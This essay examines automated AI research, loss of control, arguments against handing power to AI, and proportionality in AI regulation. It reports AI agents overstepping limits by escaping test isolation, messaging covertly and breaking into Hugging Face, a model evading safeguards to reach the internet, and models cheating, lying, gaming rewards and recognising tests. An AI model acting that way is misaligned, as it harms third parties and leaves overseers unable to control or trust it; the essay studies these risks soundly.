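The number matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

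In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it a poor guide to the overall level of risk, although the report's conclusion may still have been correct.

### Who could stop the work, and who could check it

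The companies' leaders had the authority to stop AI development inside their own firms, and used it. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. These decisions show that a stop can work when management wants one, but they are weaker evidence on whether a safety officer could have stopped the same work against management's wishes.

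Nobody outside the companies had comparable power over the pace of AI development. KSL reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Business Standard notes that the EU's AI Act and the newer laws in California and New York require measures such as risk assessments, safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, but do not limit how fast models may improve themselves. The power to stop therefore lay with people whose companies would be hurt by stopping. OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position.

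People had more authority over AI development than knowledge of it, and even those with the best view of the process could not say precisely how fast it was going. METR's staff changed their minds several times about what might slow Anthropic down as they received more detailed information, and ended with little confidence in their view that nothing obvious would do so in the next twelve months. Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to fit the evidence together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

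If the pace doubles, reviewers also have half as much time to assess each gain in ability. The company can hire more people, but some tests take a fixed time, such as those that track how a model behaves over several weeks of work.

METR's visit gave people some information that did not come only from an AI or the company's publicity. Its staff saw internal test scores and could question researchers, but they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data and doing analysis for the project, and the company held back a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it free access to models. An auditor in this position can catch a mistaken conclusion more easily than a misleading choice of data.

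The public is in a worse position than METR. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

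His second reason is serious, but it does not apply to a government inspector bound to secrecy. Thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Without a subpoena or a similar measure, Anthropic answers for its pace mainly to its own directors and, since its stock market debut in November, to shareholders, who see no more of the evidence than the public does.

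### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not meant them to attack a real company.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI then moved to contain them. It presumably could have shut the agents down on the first day, but it did not know that it needed to.

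METR published its own brief investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Reviewing every message and file for ten seconds each would have taken one person more than 190 hours, so even if OpenAI had recorded every message, it might not have understood in time what was happening. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

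OpenAI reacted faster in September. By its own account, a model in training got past security safeguards on the 20th and gained access to the internet without permission. The company found the fault itself, stopped the training run, and had reported the incident by the 25th. This is better evidence of control than a promise that such a stop would work. But the incident came only two months after the first, when the company had good reason to be watching closely.

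### Evidence of a lasting loss of control

None of this amounts to a lasting loss of control, because people regained it each time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scale that Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, which ranks losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to end, a "bounded" loss of control does great harm but people can still end it, and a "strict" one does great harm and is very hard to end. The Hugging Face break-in probably belongs near the bottom of this scale, since OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them.

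The break-in shows that many agents can leave the limits of a test and work together for days before their developer understands what they are doing. It is much weaker evidence of what they would do if people tried to stop them. People had given these agents hacking tasks, so the hacking itself is no sign of a hidden wish for power. Their hacking of a real company is better evidence of a fault.

The successful containment doesn't prove much about later models either. A more capable model might cover its tracks or copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed. The public record contains only detected incidents, and Uuk and colleagues warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe failures, trace them to their source or recover from them. A short list of known incidents is therefore only mildly reassuring.

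Uuk and colleagues reviewed contrary evidence in October 2026, assessing 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed any of these tests could support only a "speculative" verdict, however striking its result.

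None of the eight properties was rated "highly plausible". Six were rated "weakly plausible": agency, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation), persuasion, reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended task), self-preservation and strategic deception. Situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, was rated "weakly implausible". Only two studies covered autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without help, and their findings conflicted.

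These results should lower anyone's confidence that experiments have already shown that AI systems can escape control. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has warned about such risks for years, so they had no obvious motive to play the evidence down. The authors also think that their selection probably leaned towards studies with alarming results, because these attract more attention than studies that find nothing, yet their verdict was still only "weakly plausible".

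However, "weakly plausible" is a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability, so it does not mean improbable. The models in the studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are older than every model in the incidents of July and September 2026. Some of the missing evidence may never be collected, because the most realistic test of whether a system can spread across the internet would be to let it try, which no responsible laboratory would do.

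The review also leaves out "passive" loss of control, the kind of failure that bears most directly on AI development. It covers systems that resist correction in pursuit of their own goals. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions because of competition or trust, and the decisions then become too complex for anyone to oversee. A company whose staff approve research they can no longer follow would be an example, even if its models never deceived anybody.

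The developers say full recursive self-improvement has not happened. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has an interest in reassuring investors and regulators, but METR's findings support him. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish reports that METR concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

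Humans could passively lose control of AI development even without full self-improvement. If Claude led 90 percent of Anthropic's research and a few employees approved the results without understanding them, the self-improvement would still count as only partial.

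## Whether people should keep control, and which people

A company whose staff approve research they cannot follow gives up control without deciding to. People could also give it up on purpose by transferring major decisions to AI systems, which is called a handover. In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly rejected this idea, which critics were calling "handoverism". The two main arguments for rejecting it are that people may have a right to govern themselves, and that they may need the power to correct AI systems whose aims they cannot verify.

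### Self-government

Dario Amodei argued for self-government in a post on X on 25 November 2026, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He wrote that since the Greeks and Romans, advocates of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

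The argument has three premises:

- People are entitled to make the major decisions about their shared future.
- They keep that right even if somebody else would decide better.
- Under government by AI, they would no longer make those decisions.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A country doesn't lose its right to independence because a neighbour would run its hospitals better. The neighbour may send doctors and advice, but the country's own people decide whether to accept them. Anyone who judges governments purely by results will reject this premise. People who accept it may still doubt Amodei's "never". If an AI government could prevent a famine that the elected government was about to cause, a short loss of self-government might be the lesser wrong.

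The third premise fails if people choose the AI themselves and can dismiss it. Voters who appoint an AI system to run the power grid, on terms they can cancel, have used their right to decide. The argument rules out a handover that people never authorised or cannot reverse, but it allows much delegation.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, bases the right on history instead. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people built civilisation and may therefore keep control of it, even if AI systems one day "join that conversation". This is a weaker basis, because people have a claim to decide as those who must live with the result, whoever built the institutions. If AI systems ever had interests of their own, they might also have some claim to a share in decisions, but that would be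 much less than handing them control.

### Insurance

The other argument is about preventing harm and doesn't depend on anybody's rights. Nobody can yet verify what an AI system will aim at once it has power, and a powerful system with the wrong aims could do enormous harm. People who can correct the system or switch it off can limit that harm. Keeping this ability is a kind of insurance, worth having if it is likely to prevent greater losses than it causes.

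Suppose people value a good future at 100, and keeping control of an AI reduces that by 3 because they sometimes overrule good advice. If the AI's aims turn out to be wrong, people in control can correct it and lose another 10 instead of all 100. Control then saves 90 if the aims are wrong and loses 3 in any case, so it is worth keeping if the chance of wrong aims is above one in thirty. If people lost 30 through their own mistakes instead of 3, the chance would have to be above one in three.

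Nobody knows the real chance, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training AI on human feedback, gave three public lectures in November. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores in training. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Tests don't settle the matter. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

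Some researchers are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. One of his reasons is that researchers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". But they can recover from a failure only if they can still correct the system, so his optimism supports continuing step by step under human control rather than handing control over.

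The insurance argument would fail if people could reliably verify an AI's aims and know that those aims would stay the same, or if evidence showed that correction doesn't work. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) paraphrases Christiano as saying that if developers rush ahead, they will probably lose control of their AI systems, and their risk assessments will probably miss this until it is too late. The insurance would then fail to protect people. They should not build such a system for now, since deliberately handing it control would leave them no safer.

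The two arguments lead to different conclusions about an AI system that people know to have good aims. On 30 November OpenAI published an essay that proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company argued that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. If people could be certain that such a system was aligned, someone who wanted control only as insurance would have no further objection, but someone who valued self-government still would.

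### The case for handover

The most direct argument for handover is that AI might govern better. Governments start wars by miscalculation and neglect slow-moving dangers, and an AI system could take in far more information and would not have to win elections. The best reply is that people can get most of this benefit from advice. In an earlier essay that he quotes in his post, Amodei described AI helping citizens resolve conflicts and find common ground while they keep making the decisions themselves. Compared with this, a handover changes the outcome only when people would have rejected the AI's advice. Some of those rejections would be foolish, but they would also include every case in which people catch the AI making a mistake.

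In a lecture published on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own, Ball describes how competition might lead to a handover to AI. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to step back. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose their leading place in it without choosing to. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, observed that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

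This forecast doesn't show that the result would be good. Companies caught in such a race have as much reason to want a rule that binds all of them as to give in to the pressure. The pressure may also be weaker than Ball suggests. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that people can supervise AI agents much as they supervise employees, by handing over routine tasks and keeping strategic decisions for themselves. But its author admits that he often didn't understand what his coding agent was asking permission to do, and soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. If a careful user does that on his own laptop, a company racing its rivals may give similar permission to the agents that work on its research.

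The most uncomfortable argument for handing control to AI is that "human control" could mean control by very few humans. Ball points out in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A state with automated forces, an automated bureaucracy and revenue from data centres could do without that cooperation, and people could lose their power while still voting. Someone who fears this might prefer an impartial AI to a handful of executives or generals.

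But those same few people would probably build the AI and choose its aims. Handing power to it would then make their choices permanent, and the public would have to trust that it was impartial. Ball's own remedy is a balance of power in which no person, company or small group can dominate the rest.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

Ball told Axios, an American news site, that handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though not everyone who expected it thought it would be good. His claim of a "silent consensus" is hard to test because people who stay silent leave no record of their views. The heads of the companies, however, put their opposition in writing.

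In early November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should constrain AI progress. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* adds that in September he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he also wants companies to guard against accidental and intentional transfers of control.

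On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that AI would soon automate its own research. Two days earlier, a mathematician had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after working with Anthropic's Claude. Wang called AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than that proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He thought models still lacked know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine people controlling either unconstrained self-improvement or a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. He therefore urged the industry to leave its "default path" and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial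 Superintelligence*.

The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest part of Wang's argument. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a computer can help them. An AI researcher has to choose among experiments that take weeks and may give unclear results, and experimentation is one of the gaps Wang lists. His conclusion is also less definite than his premises. If nobody can control a superintelligence that far above human ability, the natural inference is that nobody should build one, yet Wang says he strongly believes a future in which everyone has more agency is possible. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path. In another post the next day, Wang cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to spend most of their computing power on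 customers rather than on self-improvement.

Axios brought Anthropic into the dispute on 25 November. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises its report, in which unnamed sources said that some employees associated with Amodei believed people would and should safely hand over authority to AI. A follow-up story, reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), mentions a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is poor evidence of what Amodei believes, and he has written the opposite. Thezvi found Amodei's post consistent with his earlier public statements, but wondered what "democratic control" would mean in practice.

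In the post, Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" but said he had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. He also treated building new AI models as a task, though one that may need limits. This task is the hardest to separate from governance, because an AI system that designs its successor without human understanding helps decide the successor's aims, and so the advice that governments and companies later receive. Amodei accepts part of this point, since he wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

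The views of three other participants come here only from thezvi's summaries. He reports that Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, disavowed the "silent consensus". The computer scientist Boaz Barak, thezvi says, wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitoring, but thinks they will quickly lose it on the current path. Apollo Research, which warned in a study of handoff inside AI companies that faults could pass from one model to the next, wants the government to receive reports on how much of the research process AI has taken over.

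None of these people defended a handover of government. Thezvi complains that rejecting it isn't a plan. As far as he can tell, every proposed alternative is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all. OpenAI partly agrees in its essay. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company said it would rather do without superintelligence than let people lose control of their future to it. But Rodriguez notes that, under a provision in OpenAI's safety framework since 2025, the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI lowers its requirements whenever a competitor does, its promise never to give up control offers little protection.

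### An AI that decides better than any government

Suppose an AI system has advised forty governments for twenty years. When governments followed its advice, their people became healthier and richer, and when governments refused it, they usually regretted doing so. Independent reviewers agree that the system makes better decisions than any government. The forty countries are now considering letting it rule, either with citizens able to vote to take back control at any time, or permanently, which some supporters prefer because they fear that politicians would otherwise undo good policies.

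The insurance argument is compatible with a reversible transfer but counts heavily against a permanent one. The record shows how the AI behaved while governments could still reject its advice, but not how it would behave once they couldn't. Astra's testers faced the same difficulty, since a system may act differently when nobody can respond to what it does. If people somehow had proof that the AI's aims were good and would never change, the insurance argument would no longer count against a permanent transfer.

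The self-government argument would still count against the transfer. Even if every living adult voted for it, they would be giving away decisions that belong partly to people not yet born. Constitutions also bind later generations, but those generations can amend them. Supporters could reply that later generations will live longer and better under the AI, which may convince anyone who cares only about results. Amodei's comparison with autocracy explains why others won't be convinced. Even if people vote for a dictator and are happy under him, their grandchildren still have a complaint if they can never vote him out.

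The reversible version is acceptable on both arguments, but it may not stay reversible. After thirty years, few living officials would ever have drawn up a budget. If the AI also ran the police and the army, a vote to dismiss it would take effect only if the AI chose to obey. The countries could guard against this by running one ministry without the AI for a month each year and by keeping the armed forces under human command. They would lose some of the benefits of better government, but if a ministry could no longer manage the month, they would find out before they needed to take everything back.

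### Which people

The obvious candidates to exercise human control are a company's managers, its government, a group of governments and the public. Managers can shut the system down most directly and understand it best, but they also profit from its use. Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asks in Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* whether a few dominant companies in Silicon Valley should set safety standards for the whole world.

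A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how a company and its government can each claim the right to control AI. Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* records Ball's account of the dispute, in which a 2024 contract barred the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill with no human intervention. When Anthropic refused to give up these restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible, complained of depending on a provider that "wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026). Anthropic was defending human control over each killing, while Michael wanted the government to control its own army. Michael's side has the better claim to speak for the public because voters can remove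 a government. But a government that can watch everyone is harder to remove, so the ban on mass surveillance helps protect the elections that support his side's claim.

Amodei told CBS in September that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange. Joint governance would make it harder for one leader to seize the technology, but it would exclude people in countries outside the group, who would bear the same risks.

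Obsolete itself objects that a democratic process would start with whether to build such AI at all. Anthropic once helped convene about 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles for Claude, but the company decided what to do with their answers. In 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

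Zuckerberg would give control to individuals. In a 2025 letter, reproduced in SV Daily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. This might spread the benefits widely, but it would give people control only over how they use AI. They would still have no say in its development, such as whether Meta trains the next model. Ball adds that the balance of power is also wrong in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of others.

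### A developer that defies the public

Suppose a developer fully controls its model. Its staff understand the model and can switch it off, and its directors answer to the shareholders. Most of the public want the developer to stop training more powerful models, but it continues. This is plausible, since Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

If "human control" means control by the company's managers, this developer passes the test. It fails if people have a right to decide their shared future, though the poll does not amount to a decision, because respondents did not have to choose between particular laws or accept their drawbacks. The developer would have a better defence if an elected legislature had debated and allowed the training than if no public body had considered it.

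Human control is only partial insurance for the public. The directors can correct the model when it departs from their wishes, but if those wishes are harmful, better control helps the directors carry them out. For this reason, Stephen Casper, a Harvard specialist in AI governance, would halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, as he tells Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. Casper is right that a company can align a model with itself and against everyone else, but halting the research seems too drastic, because a system that obeyed nobody would also endanger the public.

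If the public wants the developer to go faster than its own engineers think safe, the argument from self-government seems to support deferring to the voters, while the argument from insurance supports deferring to the engineers. But the voters of one country would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else. Americans make up only about 4 percent of the world's people, and their right to govern themselves doesn't include a right to impose that risk on the rest.

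It therefore makes sense to require approval from several bodies for any step that nobody can reverse. Suppose the company's safety officer, a national regulator and an international panel each catch half of all dangerous projects and wrongly block a tenth of the safe ones. If they judge independently, only one dangerous project in eight gets past all three, compared with one in two if the safety officer decides alone. But they also block 27 of every 100 safe projects instead of 10, and the people those projects would have helped lose the benefits.

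## Proportionality as a test of risks and of restrictions

Proportionality requires that a project's benefits justify the risks it poses to other people, and that restrictions be no heavier than necessary. A safeguard that blocks 27 safe projects in every 100 therefore needs a justification. Lawyers and regulators have developed a test for each requirement, and the two tests put the burden of proof on opposite parties.

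### Drug approval and the test of risks

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug without approval, and applicants must submit full reports of their safety studies, according to the statute on GovInfo. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides on applications, interprets "safe" to mean that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A cancer drug that makes most patients ill can therefore be considered safe, while a headache pill with the same side effects would not be.

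A federal appeals court confirmed in *513 F2d 1063 Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (OpenJurist) that the drug company has to prove its case. Under a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FDA may refuse a drug because there is too little information to tell whether it is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

### The legal steps for restrictions

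Courts in many countries use a different test when a government limits somebody's rights. UK Human Rights Blog (2013) quotes a version from the UK Supreme Court, which comes down to four questions:

- Legitimate aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
- Suitability: does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
- Necessity: could the government have used a less intrusive measure?
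- Balance: given how severe the consequences are, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

The UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) concerned an order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear weapons programme. Five of the nine judges found the order disproportionate because the Treasury had singled out one bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. The other four would have given the Treasury more latitude. A government that stopped one AI developer's training run but not a similar rival's would be open to the same objection.

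The necessity step is easier to pass than it sounds. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the constitutional clause that permits limits on rights, explains that a government need not accept a milder measure that works less well, but must show that no milder measure would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner".

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, considers balancing the most important step of the proportionality test. Barak's (2012) *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)* describes a security law that barred Israelis' spouses in the occupied territories from entering Israel. Ten judges split evenly on whether the extra security the ban offered over individual checks justified the added harm to human dignity, and the eleventh rejected the law at the necessity step.

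The four questions in the Canadian test are worth asking about any restriction, because when a government stops a company from training a model, the company's customers also lose something. This goes further than Canadian courts do, since they apply the test only after finding that a measure limits a right, and a company's wish to train a model may not be a fundamental right.

### When nobody knows the facts

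The burden of proof decides who loses when the facts remain unknown. Barak (2012) notes in *The burden of proof* that it plays no part in legal questions, such as whether an aim is proper.

If nobody can tell whether a planned model would be dangerous, whether it may be trained depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule like the one for drugs, the developer is not allowed to train the model because it cannot prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the government must instead justify stopping the developer, the training goes ahead because the government cannot prove the danger. Two people who agree on all the facts, and on how little anyone knows, can therefore disagree about whether the training should be allowed.

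Courts soften this contrast. In Canada the government normally has to show that a restriction is more likely than not to be justified, but when the science is inconclusive, judges may accept reason and logic as evidence of a "reasonable apprehension of harm". Mondaq's *supreme court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* reports a similar allowance in Britain, where an aim of vital national importance may justify measures that advance it less directly. A government that feared losing control over AI would therefore not have to wait for that to happen before imposing restrictions.

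### UNESCO's principle, clause by clause

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily, contains a principle called "Proportionality and Do No Harm". Most of the principle's clauses require people who build or use AI to justify what they do, but some of the wording resembles the legal test for restrictions.

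The principle first states that AI does not necessarily help people or the environment to flourish. This statement does not require risks or restrictions to be proportionate, but it is a reason not to presume in a developer's favour.

UNESCO also requires that no process in an AI system's life cycle exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims. It includes research and development in the life cycle, so the requirement covers training runs. The requirement applies two ideas from the test for restrictions, necessity and legitimate aim, to developers. In one respect this is stricter than drug approval, because a developer who needs only a narrow model for medical research fails the requirement by training a general one, even if the general model's benefits outweigh its risks.

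The next clause requires a risk assessment and measures to "preclude" harm whenever harm is possible. It does not mention benefits, and because the mere possibility of harm triggers it, it comes close to the precautionary principle. Read literally, it would stop most large projects, since few safeguards rule out all harm.

Anyone who chooses to use AI must then justify both the choice and the method in three ways. The method must be proportional to a legitimate aim, which is again a requirement about risks. It must not violate human rights, whatever the benefit. It must also suit its context and have rigorous scientific foundations, so a lack of evidence counts against the user, as it does against a drug company.

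The last two clauses require a human to make the final decision when the effects may be hard or impossible to reverse, or when lives are at stake. They also prohibit using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

UNESCO addresses restrictions in a separate paragraph from its proportionality principle. That paragraph requires any limit on human rights to be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A company challenging a licensing law would need to cite that paragraph instead of the proportionality principle, and would first have to show that the law limits a human right.

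### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act divides AI systems into tiers, mainly by use. It bans a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, if the provider meets requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, and most other systems have few or no new duties.

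The bans settle the question about risks for every company, so none can escape them by showing that its own social scoring is useful. In the high-risk tier, the provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but need not show that the benefits outweigh it. Unlike a useless drug, a useless product could therefore pass if its risks were small. The tiers meet the demand that restrictions be proportionate, because they reserve the heaviest duties for the most dangerous uses.

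Tiers based on use leave out most AI development, and China's risk grades might too. The Act largely exempts research and testing until a system or model reaches the market. Even the separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models don't require providers to show that a model was worth training.

### The California report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested a report on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, start from the principle that targeted interventions should balance the technology's benefits and its material risks. Drug regulators weigh benefits and risks in a similar way, but here the balance determines how far the state should intervene, not whether a developer may build a model. The report's main demand is about restrictions, since it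 describes proportionate regulation as obligations that match the risk, that organisations can afford to meet and that do not curb innovation.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy does not treat a lack of observed harm as a reason to do nothing. It accepts theory and simulation as evidence, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. It also advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. That baseline is sensible for a chatbot that explains chemistry, but less helpful for a model that would do most of the research for its successor, because no older technology has done that.

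The report's most useful point for AI development is that a developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only after building it and measure its effects on the public only after release. A rule on whether a training run may start can therefore use the planned computing power or the previous model's test results, but not the new model's abilities.

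Governments have mostly used computing power to decide which AI models get extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, set one ten times higher. Both thresholds are rough proxies for danger, and better training methods could produce a model that automates research while staying below both.

### The training run under both tests

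Under the test of risks, the directors who want a model to do most of the research for its successor must justify training it. They may count only the benefits this run adds. If the present model and human researchers would make the same medical discoveries two years later, the benefit is having them two years sooner. Keeping ahead of the rival benefits shareholders, but it benefits the public only if the rival would be more careless. The directors must weigh these benefits against the risk that nobody will be able to correct the research, and all their evidence about that risk comes from weaker models. A regulator that worked like the FDA would refuse approval for lack of information.

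The refusal need not be final. Drug companies usually test a new drug on a few volunteers before testing it on thousands. The developer could train a smaller model, let it lead a tenth of the research, have outsiders check the results and then apply again. But a drug trial mainly endangers people who agreed to take part, while an AI test can harm people who didn't, as happened with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

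When the proportionality test is applied to a restriction, the government has to justify the restriction. Keeping people able to correct AI development is clearly an important enough aim, so the choice between a ban, a delay and mandatory outside testing depends on the other three steps of the test.

A ban on such training runs would be the most certain to work, provided that it also bound the rival. The public would also lose the most under a ban, because it would forgo the benefits even of runs that would have been safe. The government would have to show that neither a delay nor testing would be enough.

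A six-month delay sacrifices less, but it is suitable only if people use the time to reduce the risk, since otherwise it would merely postpone the danger. They could test the emergency stop, or teach more of the staff to follow the model's work.

Outside testing is the lightest of the three restrictions. Testers cannot examine a model before it exists, so they would have to start with the present model and test again at fixed points during the training run. They would also need the power to halt the run. OpenAI released Astra after its testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, so requiring tests achieves little unless the model must also pass them.

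Testing with the power to halt is probably the least restrictive measure that could work, but the case for it is fragile. If models become so good at recognising tests that the results are no longer reliable, the government can argue that testing does not achieve its aim in a real and substantial manner and that a delay or ban is necessary.

A narrower ban may be better than any of these. Much of the danger comes from having the model do the research on its successor, rather than from training it. The government could allow the training and the medical work, but forbid the developer to hand most of its AI research to the model until its staff had shown outsiders that they could follow that research. The developer would still need to isolate the model strictly during training, since one of OpenAI's models got onto the internet while it was being trained.

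The run and the ban can both fail the proportionality test. The run may not be worth its risks, and a ban on this developer alone would only give the lead to its rival. In that case, the directors should not start the run, and the government should write a better law.

### People who bear the risk without the benefit

A calculation that only adds up gains and losses would hide unfairness in who bears the risks of AI and who benefits. A patient who takes a drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, but a frontier developer's shareholders and customers may gain a great deal from a training run whose risks fall on everyone. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt but cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society.

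Proportionality can, however, consider the harm to particular people instead of totals. Barak describes a ruling on part of Israel's security fence in the West Bank. The court accepted that the route served security and that no alternative would have done so with less harm, and the landowners were to receive compensation. It still rejected the route because the harm of cutting farmers off from their land was out of proportion to the added security. An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a training run is justified to the people who would gain least from it.

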